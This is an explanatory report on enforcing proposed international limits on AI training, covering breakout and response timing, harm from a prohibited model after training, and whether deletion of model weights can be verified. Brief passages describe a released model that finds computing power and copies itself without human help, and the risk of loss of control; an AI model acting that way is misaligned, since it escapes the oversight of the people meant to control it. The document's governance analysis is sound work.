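# What responses can still achieve after a prohibited AI model has finished training

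## What an AI agreement prohibits and what exists when training ends

International agreements to limit artificial intelligence (AI) are still only proposals. The detailed ones mostly would restrict training, the long computation that produces an AI model, because training a powerful model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. States that joined would promise not to train models above a certain size and would let others check that they complied. A state, or a developer that it shelters, might still finish a training run that the agreement forbids. That state or developer is then the violator, and its product is a prohibited model. Other states would have to work out which of their aims they could still achieve once the model exists and the violator can copy it.

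### What training leaves behind

A current AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, and some have trillions. The weights are random when training starts. The developer's computers feed text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. They repeat this for weeks or months. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes.

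Hardware breaks down during long training runs, so developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current weights. Each checkpoint is itself a model, which its owner can run or continue training on other chips.

Training also has stages. Pre-training, usually the largest, gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training then shapes it for particular work, through fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the computers score the model's attempts at a task and adjust its weights towards what scored well. Developers often continue post-training after a model is in use, so the date on which training ends is not always clear. A workable convention is to treat a run as ended once a usable model exists, and to count everything later as further training.

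On the day training ends, the model is a set of files. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. The violator also has the checkpoints, the training code and data, the chips, and staff who know how to do it again. Bombing the data centre the next morning would destroy the chips but not the copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Running the finished model (inference) takes much less hardware than training it did.

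### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that believes superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. They define artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their proposal limits the number of operations used in training instead.

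| Limit | What it applies to | Rule above the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Prohibited |
| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training, including any training of models older than the agreement | Prohibited |
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Any cluster of connected chips | Only at declared and monitored sites |

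An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would exceed the sixteen-chip limit by accident. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work in a low-precision number format and spend half their time on useful work, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each chip then performs about 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, a cluster of sixteen chips could escape monitoring and train a small model (10^22 FLOP) in 7.3 days, but it would need two years to train a prohibited one (10^24 FLOP).

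The same calculation is less reassuring for post-training. At that speed, sixteen chips reach the draft's 10^23 limit in about 73 days, so a group could secretly do as much further training as the draft ever permits.

The 10^24 FLOP limit was already below the state of the art when Scher and colleagues chose it. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. The draft agreement allows those models to stay in use. Many are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running them, so they try only to prevent large modifications. These models were trained lawfully, but a prohibited model whose weights had leaked would be just as hard to recall.

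Limits on computing power also become less effective over time, because better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year, so the draft also restricts research on AI algorithms. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, adds that as the threshold falls, a forbidden run fits into smaller buildings, which existing methods struggle to detect.

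Under the draft, an Executive Council would act on violations. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and a technical body under it would track chips and monitor how their owners use them. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a state has five days to answer an inquiry. If the Council confirms a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. These range from trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans to, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks. But the Council decides by consensus, so on a plain reading either power could block a finding against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the draft commits both countries to using, and on Protective Actions that it takes alone, subject to the Council's review.

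States that use force must also stop once the activity they are targeting has ceased. That rule is easier to apply to a training run in progress than to a finished one, although the draft forbids deploying superintelligence as well as developing it. Scher and colleagues say that their framework focuses on preventing training, and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

### Breakout, detection and response

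Arms control specialists use the word breakout for a dash to a forbidden capability before anyone can interfere. For AI, breakout time runs from the start of the violation to a usable prohibited model. Detection time runs from the same starting point until other states are confident that a violation is happening, which is later than the first suspicious satellite image. Response time runs from detection until a measure has a physical or economic effect, and so includes the days or months that governments spend deciding. Other states can stop the model from coming into existence only if

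detection time + response time < breakout time.

Suppose a violator begins a 120-day training run and other states become confident of it on day 45, leaving 75 days to stop it. A measure that takes 10 days to work, such as cutting the site's electricity, would stop the run on day 55, before it is half done. A measure that takes 180 days, perhaps a trade embargo, would take effect on day 225, which is 105 days after training ends. Even if the other states had been confident on day 1, the embargo would come two months too late. Whether the quicker measure works depends entirely on when they detect the run, and it would fail if they were not confident until day 111.

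In practice, checkpoints make the calculation worse for the responders. The violator keeps them, so a run that other states interrupt on day 55 can resume at another site from the last checkpoint. A late checkpoint may also already be good enough to use, which would make breakout time shorter than the planned run.

Larger training runs are also easier to detect. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, about 100 H100s would cross the 10^24 limit in 120 days, while 10,000 would reach roughly 10^26, a hundred times the limit. They think intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 such chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The smallest illegal run would therefore be very hard to detect, but it would also be the least useful to a violator, because many older models already exceed the limit. A violator that wanted a real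 advantage would need a site that others have a fair chance of finding, at least until better algorithms reduce the number of chips required.

A violator could also use fewer chips by training for longer. In ordinary competition, a run is worth continuing only for a limited time, because when algorithms, chip prices and budgets improve quickly, a developer who starts later can overtake one who started earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, estimates this limit from trends in all three. An agreement that slowed everyone else would weaken this pressure, so a patient violator could continue a run for longer. Other states would have more time to detect the run but fewer signs of it to find, because it would use fewer chips.

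Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving the world's AI chips in existence keeps breakout time short. If states scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, they write, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this to keep the benefits of existing models, and rely on verification and political will to compensate for the shorter breakout time. The draft agreement does, however, let the Executive Council cap yearly chip production so that no state builds up the capacity for a quick breakout.

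Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows why such a cap could matter. The paper is an economist's model of a pause between two AI powers, one of them six months behind. If the follower cheats, the leader's response is to restart its own programme, and it keeps its lead only if

D + ℓ < T,

where D is the delay before detection, ℓ the delay in restarting, and T the time the follower needs to catch up. (The full condition also allows for the pause ending on schedule before the response is ready.) Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so T shrinks even when both sides comply. It is 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Detection ten months into a violation is soon enough at the beginning of the pause and too late a year on. The figures come from a scenario that Gan uses for illustration, so the direction of the change deserves more trust than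 the dates.

Gan's condition has the same form as the one for stopping a model, but the response is to restart one's own programme. This doesn't halt the violator's run, and it can still be worthwhile after that run has finished. Each response has its own deadline, the last moment at which it can prevent what it is meant to prevent. The end of training is the deadline for stopping the model from existing, but it is disputed whether it is also the effective deadline for everything else.

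Little has been published on this part of enforcement. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open what should trigger a response once inspectors have found a violation, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers verification but leaves out enforcement. Response time is therefore the least studied of the three quantities, although governments control it more directly than the other two.

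### Where diplomacy stands

As of December 2026, no agreement that prohibits training is in force, and the talks that governments have announced cover other subjects. At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Two months later in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how that would work, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

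United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which have a narrower subject and a longer history, ended in Geneva on 21 November without binding rules. The participants gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, according to the Associated Press's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Britain has made the most ambitious current proposal. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue through its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None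 of the four limits training. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law. According to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable are likely to make consensus hard.

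Scher and colleagues did not expect their draft to be adopted all at once. They outline a sequence in which the two powers first track their own chips and set up secure channels between senior officials, and only later negotiate limits. The September agreement on incidents resembles one of those early steps. So nobody has yet seen a state break a training ban, and evidence on what would follow has to come from proposals, lawfully built models, and the record of other arms control regimes.

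### What other states could still try

If a prohibited run finishes, other states have six main responses left.

- They can demand that the violator delete the weights, and try to verify that it has done so.
- They can deny it the computing power to run the model on a large scale, or insist on monitoring the chips it uses.
- They can limit further training, so that the model does not improve.
- They can try to block public release, which Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, counts among the events that could cost governments their ability to restrain AI.
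- They can accept that the violator will keep the model for internal use, inside its own laboratories and ministries, and threaten a price for using it against others.
- They can strengthen their own defences, such as the security of their software, during the capability lag, the time it takes other developers to match what the model can do.

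## The argument that a response must act before training ends

All six responses would start after the point when the agreement's drafters think the best chance to act has passed. Scher and colleagues write that states need to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control both the training and the running of models. Barnett, who also worked on the draft, gives the fullest version of the argument, which has four stated premises and a fifth that is mostly implicit in both texts.

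1. Weights are cheap to copy, and an ordinary training run already spreads many copies across many chips.
2. Nobody can verify that a violator has deleted every copy. Even a violator that had honestly erased everything might be unable to prove it.
3. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett puts training at 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips and running at only a few.
4. Outsiders can hardly see internal use. Scher and colleagues think it much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.
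5. A model that the violator can still run, even on a small scale, can do most of the harm that the agreement exists to prevent.

A violator who has the model can keep it, because copying it is easy and no one can verify that every copy has been deleted. They can also use it, because running it takes modest hardware and is hard to detect. If small-scale use is enough to do the harm, no later response prevents much, so any response must come before training ends.

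Barnett's paper is more guarded. Once a dangerous model exists, the paper recommends monitoring what its developer runs and watching for weights leaving the site, but warns that this may not be enough. It concludes that containing such a model may prove prohibitively difficult and that never training it would be far easier, which doesn't imply that a late response is worthless.

### Which premises are empirical

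Hardly anyone disputes that files are easy to copy, but the other stated premises describe current technology, and evidence could weaken them. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, partly because a developer could extract weights from supposedly secure chips by measuring physical side effects of their operation. The gap between the hardware needed to train a model and the hardware needed to run it depends on the model and on how long it works on each task. Poor visibility into the running of models is partly a result of neglect. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, existing controls on computing power were designed for training, and their thresholds typically include no assumptions about inference.

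The fifth premise is harder to classify, because Barnett partly builds it into a definition. The paper is about "catastrophically dangerous" models, meaning those that could cause a catastrophe, could substantially help to develop a model that would, or could be modified to do either. If such a model needs only a few chips, small-scale use is dangerous almost by definition. But an agreement prohibits models based on the number of operations used to train them, and a model just over the 10^24 limit might only be able to do what dozens of lawful models could already do in 2025.

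The draft closes this gap by legally presuming that unauthorised work above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. That makes sense for inspectors who can't wait for test results, but it isn't evidence of what a finished model can do. The argument for acting before training ends is therefore strongest when the violator is far above the limit and weak when it is just over.

### If the value of acting declines gradually

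The rival view is that a prohibited model does its harm over time and in proportion to how much the violator can run it, so a late response still prevents the remaining harm. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) makes many of the points that support this view, though for a different purpose. It treats the number of copies a developer can run on the day a model is ready as a key quantity for governance. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. If the model needs 100 times as much computation for each task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. Stolen or published weights would then be worth less too, because whoever obtained them would still have to pay to run the model.

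A simple formula puts both views on the same footing:

H = Σ (N × h) + S.

H is the total harm, N is the number of copies running on a given day, and h is the harm each copy does that day. The sum covers all the days the model is in use. S is the harm from any successor the violator builds with the model's help. Each response affects a different part of the formula.

| Response | What it reduces | What escapes it |
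| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | N, to zero if complete | One surviving copy, from which the violator can make any number |
| Denying computing power | N, and S if a successor needs the same chips | Chips that nobody has found |
| Limiting further training | S, and any growth in h | The model as it stands |
| Blocking release | Growth of N beyond the violator's own chips | The violator's internal use |
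| Deterring use | h | Uses that the violator can hide or deny |
| Strengthening defences | h | Harms against which no defence is ready |

Deleting only some of the stored copies achieves almost nothing. Erasing nine of ten doesn't change N, the number of copies running, because the number of chips limits N rather than the number of files. Taking away some of the computing power, however, reduces the harm roughly in proportion. The effects of partial measures also multiply. If other states take away 90% of the chips and halve the harm each copy can do, 5% of the daily harm remains.

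An invented example shows how much timing can matter. A violator has enough chips to run 1,000 copies of a model, each copy does one unit of harm a day, and the model stays useful for 600 days, until defences and rival models catch up. Other states then seize most of the chips, leaving 50 copies running on hidden hardware. In one version, the violator never builds a successor. In the other, it finishes one on day 45 and publishes the weights, and the successor does 20 million units of harm whatever anyone does afterwards. A seizure before day 45 would have prevented the successor.

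| Total harm | No response | Seizure after 40 days | Seizure after 60 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No successor | 600,000 | 68,000 | 87,000 |
| Successor on day 45 | 20,600,000 | 68,000 | 20,087,000 |

Without a successor, a seizure 60 days after training ends still removes more than 85% of the harm. Each day of delay adds 950 units of harm, and the day training ended has no special importance. With a successor, the same seizure removes only 2.5% of the harm, while a seizure on day 40 would have removed 99.7%. This second version has a sharp deadline, but it falls a month and a half later than the argument predicts.

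The deadline would again be the end of training if one copy of the model could do nearly all the damage within a day or two. In that case, h would be enormous at the start and negligible afterwards. Designing a biological weapon might come close to this, but someone would still have to build the weapon, which may leave time for other measures.

Gan's model of a pause contains a published counterpart to this formula. In the model, part of the monthly chance of catastrophe comes from using a model of a given ability, and part comes from training a stronger one. Stopping development ends the second part at once. The first continues but falls as safety research accumulates. In Gan's illustrative numbers, a year of research cuts it to about 36% of its earlier level. Unrestrained development over 18 months carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, with three quarters of the danger (measured as cumulative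 hazard) in the last three months. A state that intervened in month 15 would therefore be acting before most of the danger. Gan assumed this concentration rather than measuring it, and the model covers accidents and loss of control, not a violator's deliberate attacks. It still shows that someone can take catastrophe very seriously and believe that much of the preventable danger comes after the first dangerous model.

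### Several deadlines

At least five events can close off a response, and the end of the training run is only one of them.

The violator may have a usable checkpoint before the run ends. A state that stops the run after that point prevents only the improvement that the remaining training would have brought, and measurement is needed to tell how large that improvement would be.

When a training run ends, other states lose their most visible target, because the finished model no longer needs the large cluster. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reason that rivals can probably see and sabotage each other's projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but that this could change. The draft agreement also emphasizes acting during training. A state that discovers a forbidden run must report it and, if it is still under way, halt it, but the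 article on training does not require the state to delete the weights of a finished run.

For a military or police response, when someone first moves a copy off the site matters more than when training ends. Until then, destroying or seizing the site could in principle eliminate every copy. But a violator can store checkpoints elsewhere from the first week, so surveillance that starts when other states discover the run may start too late.

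Once the weights are public, N no longer depends on the violator's own chips. If the violator has shared the weights with only a small group, Barnett thinks authorities might still stop them from spreading, though it would be extremely hard to verify that nobody had made further copies. After thousands of downloads, controlling the violator's hardware does little. The paper separately considers the release of a model that can find computing power and copy itself without human help, in which case N could grow without any further decision by the violator.

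Completing a successor model caused the cliff in the numerical example. Ord uses AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, to explain one way running a model can lead to a better one. The program played 25,000 games against itself, and for each move it ran its model thousands of times to search through possible continuations. With this search, it played better than the model alone, but much more slowly. The developers then trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen, which gave it much of that strength without the search. They repeated this cycle. Language models can generate training material in a similar way, most easily in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A violator running a prohibited model on hidden chips may therefore also be producing the training data for its successor.

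These events need not come in this order, and some may never happen. For example, a violator that wants to keep its advantage has good reason not to publish the weights. Barnett rates developing a dangerous model, releasing it, and releasing a self-copying model as almost impossible to reverse. That rating is about whether states could undo the event, not how much harm they could still prevent afterward.

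Other states may also not know which events have already happened. Barnett stresses that these thresholds cannot be seen in advance and concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty is also a reason to keep responding later. In the numerical example, suppose that on day 60 the responding states think there is only a 10% chance that the successor does not yet exist and seizing the chips would prevent it. The seizure then removes about 2.5 million units of harm on average, five times as much as if they knew they were too late.

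### What the deadline means for the design of an agreement

Designers who accept this deadline must make an agreement take effect early, most directly by setting a low limit on training. Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit too low than too high, because a mistake may be irreversible. They also make it easy to change. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower it immediately for thirty days, after which the Executive Council would have to approve the change. Tests on lawfully trained models would show when a lower limit was necessary. But lowering the limit cannot recall models that developers have already trained under the old one.

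The speed of algorithmic progress determines how long any limit lasts. The threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume is at the low end of the estimates that Barnett cites, which run up to sixtyfold. After one year at the slow rate, a developer could match a 10^24-operation run with 3.3 × 10^23 operations, which would take an unmonitored sixteen-chip cluster about eight months. At the fast rate, the developer would need 1.7 × 10^22 operations, which would take the same cluster about twelve days. These rates come from years of open research, which the draft would restrict, so they show what happens if the restrictions fail. *How to Catch a GPU* calls the threshold at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

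A low training limit may also not keep abilities low. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if its owner used 10,000 times more computation to run it. Many of the techniques available when Ord wrote stopped helping well before that point. Barnett adds that such heavy use may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. Monitoring how models are run would then matter even if nobody broke the training limit.

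The decision to leave the world's AI chips in existence shortens the breakout time, which looks like a bigger drawback if a response must come before training ends. A violator that already has chips and a building to put them in needs only the time for the training run. Construction times give an idea of how much time this saves. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for one drawing a gigawatt of power allows twelve, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The paper uses these figures to discuss how much notice a state should give before leaving an agreement. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, during which the departing state must also hand over or disable its large clusters, but a state that intends to cheat would give no notice.

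Another approach is to keep the chips but make them easier to disable. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several states renew their licences, and data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. They leave these out of the treaty text on withdrawal, where they prefer minimal measures. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes some of them central to its proposal, Plan A. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States might build new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed if the deal collapsed. Such measures shorten response time. They would also remain partly useful after training, because a disabled data centre cannot run copies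 of the model, but they would not affect chips outside the scheme.

One of the draft's technical ideas, having inspectors permit only slow connections between chips, would make a late response harder. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections than inference does, so owners could go on running approved models but couldn't easily train a prohibited one. The same sites could still be well suited to running a prohibited model trained elsewhere. Unless inspectors can also tell which model is running, controls on training alone therefore leave a successful violator much of the hardware it would need to run its model.

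*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of controls built into chips, warns that training and inference may stop being reliable categories for governance as models gain more from computation during use and from later adaptation. If a violator kept improving its model while using it, training would not end on any single day. An agreement that tied enforcement to the end of training would then need another trigger, such as a test result or a cumulative count of operations.

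### What argument alone cannot settle

Both sides can accept the formula and still disagree about the numbers in it. The case for an early deadline is strong if a few hidden chips can run enough copies of the model to do serious damage, or if the model can quickly help build a successor, but weak if useful work takes thousands of chips and the next model takes a year. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. A year later Barnett listed the companies' race to automate AI research among the trends that could end governments' ability to restrain AI. Barnett added that nobody knows how to measure whether a given system is capable enough to set off such development by itself.

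What a violator gains from a temporary lead is also uncertain. In one of Gan's simulations, the weaker power cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the stronger one, which does nothing until the pause expires. The stronger power then restarts and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. In that scenario, cheating benefits the violator only if it can do something decisive with its lead, and Gan has to assume that it can. A real violator's ability to do so depends on what its model can do, how many copies it can run, and how well prepared other states are.

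## Whether the deletion of a trained model can be verified

Complete deletion would reduce the number of running copies to zero, but the case for an early deadline rests partly on the claim that nobody could verify the deletion. An inspector can show that one drive no longer holds the weights by overwriting or crushing it. Showing that no copy exists would require knowing about every drive where someone might have put one, including those the violator hasn't mentioned, so finding empty drives isn't enough, however many there are. Nuclear inspectors can at least weigh material and compare the total with what the plants should have produced, but copying a file uses up no material that inspectors could measure.

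Random checks work well against forbidden training, but they are much less likely to find a hidden copy of a trained model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips keep records of their activity and that inspectors examine a random sample of the chips. If a forbidden run has left traces on 5% of a state's chips, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If a single copy of the weights is on one of 10,000 drives, checking 60 drives has only a 0.6% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires checking 9,500. The chances are lower still if the violator has not declared all its drives.

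Cryptographers study a formal version of this problem, in which Alice sends Bob an encrypted message and later wants proof that he has deleted it. With ordinary data, according to *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020), a certificate can convince Alice only that Bob deleted one copy. Quantum states, however, cannot in general be copied. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) uses this property in a scheme that lets Bob prove he has given up any chance of reading the message.

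The scheme wouldn't help with a prohibited model, because it works only if Bob has never held the message and the key at the same time. A violator has had the weights in readable form, on ordinary chips, since training began. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) extends the idea to clients who have only ordinary computers, but the server that stores the data must still be a quantum computer.

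### Where the copies are

Ordinary training produces many copies of a model, even when no one intends to hide any. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least thirteen chips, and developers train with many copies in parallel. If a cluster of 10,000 chips spread each copy over 64 of them, it would hold 156 copies. Cutting the power erases these copies, but not the ones saved on drives and tapes.

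A developer that saved a checkpoint every six hours for 120 days would write 480 checkpoints, and their weights would all fit on twenty 24-terabyte hard drives. Backup systems may automatically copy the checkpoints to another site. Once the model is in use, the servers that run it also hold copies, and staff may make fine-tuned or compressed versions for particular jobs. A deletion demand that covered only the final weights would miss most of these files, including late checkpoints that might be nearly as good as the final model.

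Moving 1 TB takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and 22 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second household connection. A stored copy of the weights needs no power or cooling, so satellite imagery would not reveal it. Even a violator that wanted to comply fully might have trouble listing every place where its staff and software had put copies.

### What proofs of erasure and unlearning establish

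*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) defines a proof of secure erasure as an exchange in which one computer, the verifier, gets evidence that another device has erased its memory. In the earliest software protocol, from 2010, the verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory. The device must return a short code computed from all that data, using a key that arrives only at the end. Because it can't compute the code without the key, the device has to store all the data until the key arrives, which overwrites whatever its memory held before.

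Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven such protocols on three microcontrollers, the small computers inside everyday gadgets, with a laptop as the verifier. The protocols were feasible, although slow devices needed several seconds. The largest device had 440 kilobytes of memory, and 1 TB is more than two million times as much. The researchers aimed to remove malicious software and did not try to prevent forensic recovery of the old contents.

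Scale is probably the lesser problem, since inspectors could shred a violator's drives. The more serious limit is that each proof covers only one device. Most of the protocols assume that the device is cut off from all others, because outside help would let it pass the test without erasing anything. Bursuc and colleagues assume only that communication with an outside helper is relatively slow, so their protocols time the device's answers. In an example that Gil-Pons and colleagues give for these protocols, 71 timed exchanges verify the erasure of 90% of an 8-kilobyte memory, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheating device passes. But a violator could copy the weights to another drive beforehand, then pass the test by actually erasing the tested device.

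Proofs of unlearning were developed in response to privacy laws that let people demand that a company remove their data. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer reflects particular training examples, and the proof shows that the company carried out the procedure. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) argues that inspecting the model isn't enough, because training with and without a given record can produce identical weights. In the system it proposes, the company supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran an agreed update and that the record is absent from the new training set. The paper tests the system on linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks, which are all far smaller than a frontier model.

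None of this ensures that the old model is deleted. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) addresses the risk that a company cleans one copy for show and keeps serving customers from the original. Its system runs the important steps in a protected area of an Intel processor and ties each answer that customers receive to the cleaned model. Weng and colleagues set aside the possibility that the company keeps copies, on the ground that storage costs money. That may be reasonable for an ordinary business, but the cost of storing 1 TB wouldn't deter a state. The *ZK-APEX* system (2025) likewise guarantees which model produces later answers and leaves the physical deletion of earlier weights out of scope.

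*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) covers much larger models. Its method records each step of a training run, then replays the run from an early checkpoint with the unwanted examples blanked out. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, the replay produced exactly the same weights as a separate reference run. It took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run. The method requires keeping a version of the model from before the unwanted examples came in.

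The evidence in X shows only that the data store for the replay no longer held the unwanted examples. X states that this does not establish erasure from backups, caches, checkpoints or other copies. The records include hashes, short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed, but X notes that these do not constrain a malicious operator who controls both the files and the recorded hashes. The same weakness would affect any deletion log that a violator kept itself.

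### A data centre that the weights never leave

If inspectors can't find the copies afterwards, the alternative is to stop them from spreading. Scher and Thiergart describe such a scheme, mainly as a way of knowing where a model is running. The weights stay in the data centre where the developer trained them, or at a small number of sites. Other states know about each site and may help to secure it, because the host state could try to smuggle the weights out. Scher and Thiergart rate the scheme as moderately feasible, with one to five years of development.

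Deletion would be a finite task at such a site, because inspectors would have a list of every chip and drive inside and could watch the owner wipe or destroy each one. They would still have to be confident that no copy of the weights had left earlier, which is easier because such large files take a long time to send. If the only connection out of the building carried one megabyte a second, sending 1 TB of weights would take 11.6 days using the whole connection, or 116 days if the violator hid them in a tenth of the traffic. Compression would shorten both times, and guards would still have to search people for portable drives.

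Encryption might make escaped copies useless. Scher and Thiergart consider encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. Destroying those chips and their keys would then disable every encrypted copy, wherever it was. They also consider keeping a small part of the model, perhaps one layer, in a monitored centre while the rest runs elsewhere. Destroying that part would disable the rest, provided that nobody could reproduce the destroyed part. Scher and Thiergart call this idea speculative, and they doubt that the decryption chips would be secure enough.

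Logs on the chips could help inspectors establish where the weights had been. In Shavit's design, a chip's built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory, and the developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors then check that the declared training would have produced the snapshots. The design was meant to expose forbidden training. If it were used to verify deletion, someone would have to destroy the stored snapshots and checkpoints too, because they are copies of the weights. The logs might also miss weights that a developer had extracted by measuring its chips' physical side effects.

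These measures could make the deletion of a declared model credible, though not certain. That would matter in some realistic cases, such as when a training run that inspectors had approved and were monitoring exceeds its permitted size, or when the training limit falls after a developer has lawfully trained a model above the new one. In either case, the states could still recall the model if its weights had never left a monitored site.

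A model trained in secret meets none of the conditions. Nobody was watching when the violator saved the first checkpoint, and inspectors have no trustworthy list of the violator's chips and drives. Securing the site after discovery prevents only later copying. The chips may also lack the logging software. Shavit points out that by 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even locate them. Shavit treats the copying of weights from a forbidden run as a separate problem that the design doesn't solve.

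The violator also chooses where to train, and a state that means to keep a prohibited model has a strong reason to train it away from monitored sites. Secured data centres would therefore make deletion verifiable mainly for the states least likely to cheat, though they would also force a cheating state to find and hide its own chips.

### How American regulators have enforced deletion

Governments have some experience of ordering the deletion of trained models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has reached settlements in which companies agreed to delete models built from data that the FTC said they had misused. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC first used it in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to the law firm Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024).

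The Everalbum case is the most detailed example of what the FTC accepts as proof. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever, and the case concerned its use of customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, announced in January 2021, gave the company ninety days to destroy any models developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric data. The company had to confirm the destruction in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order did not require an outside expert to examine the company's computers, but it let the FTC demand records and further sworn reports at ten days' notice and interview anyone at the company who was willing to talk. These powers were to last for at least twenty years.

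The company, by then renamed Paravision, later had to report in detail how it had complied. Its report covers the deletion in one sentence, which says that it had submitted its written confirmations on time. Mintz treats the report as a demonstration that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. They may well have, but the public evidence is the company's own statement. Paravision also reported that the products it was selling were not trained on the app's data, so it had less commercial reason to keep the old models than a violator would have for keeping a prohibited one. The report is public only because the FTC agreed to release it after years of requests, which the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* describes.

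Later settlements extended the remedy without adding a technical test. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models developed with children's personal information and again swear that it had done so. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid faced an FTC order to delete pictures collected through its face recognition system, along with any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to delete theirs. The order therefore covered copies held outside the company, but directing a third party to delete its copies isn't evidence that it has done so.

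*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a European Data Protection Board opinion that authorities may make a company retrain a model if the company processed data unlawfully while developing it.

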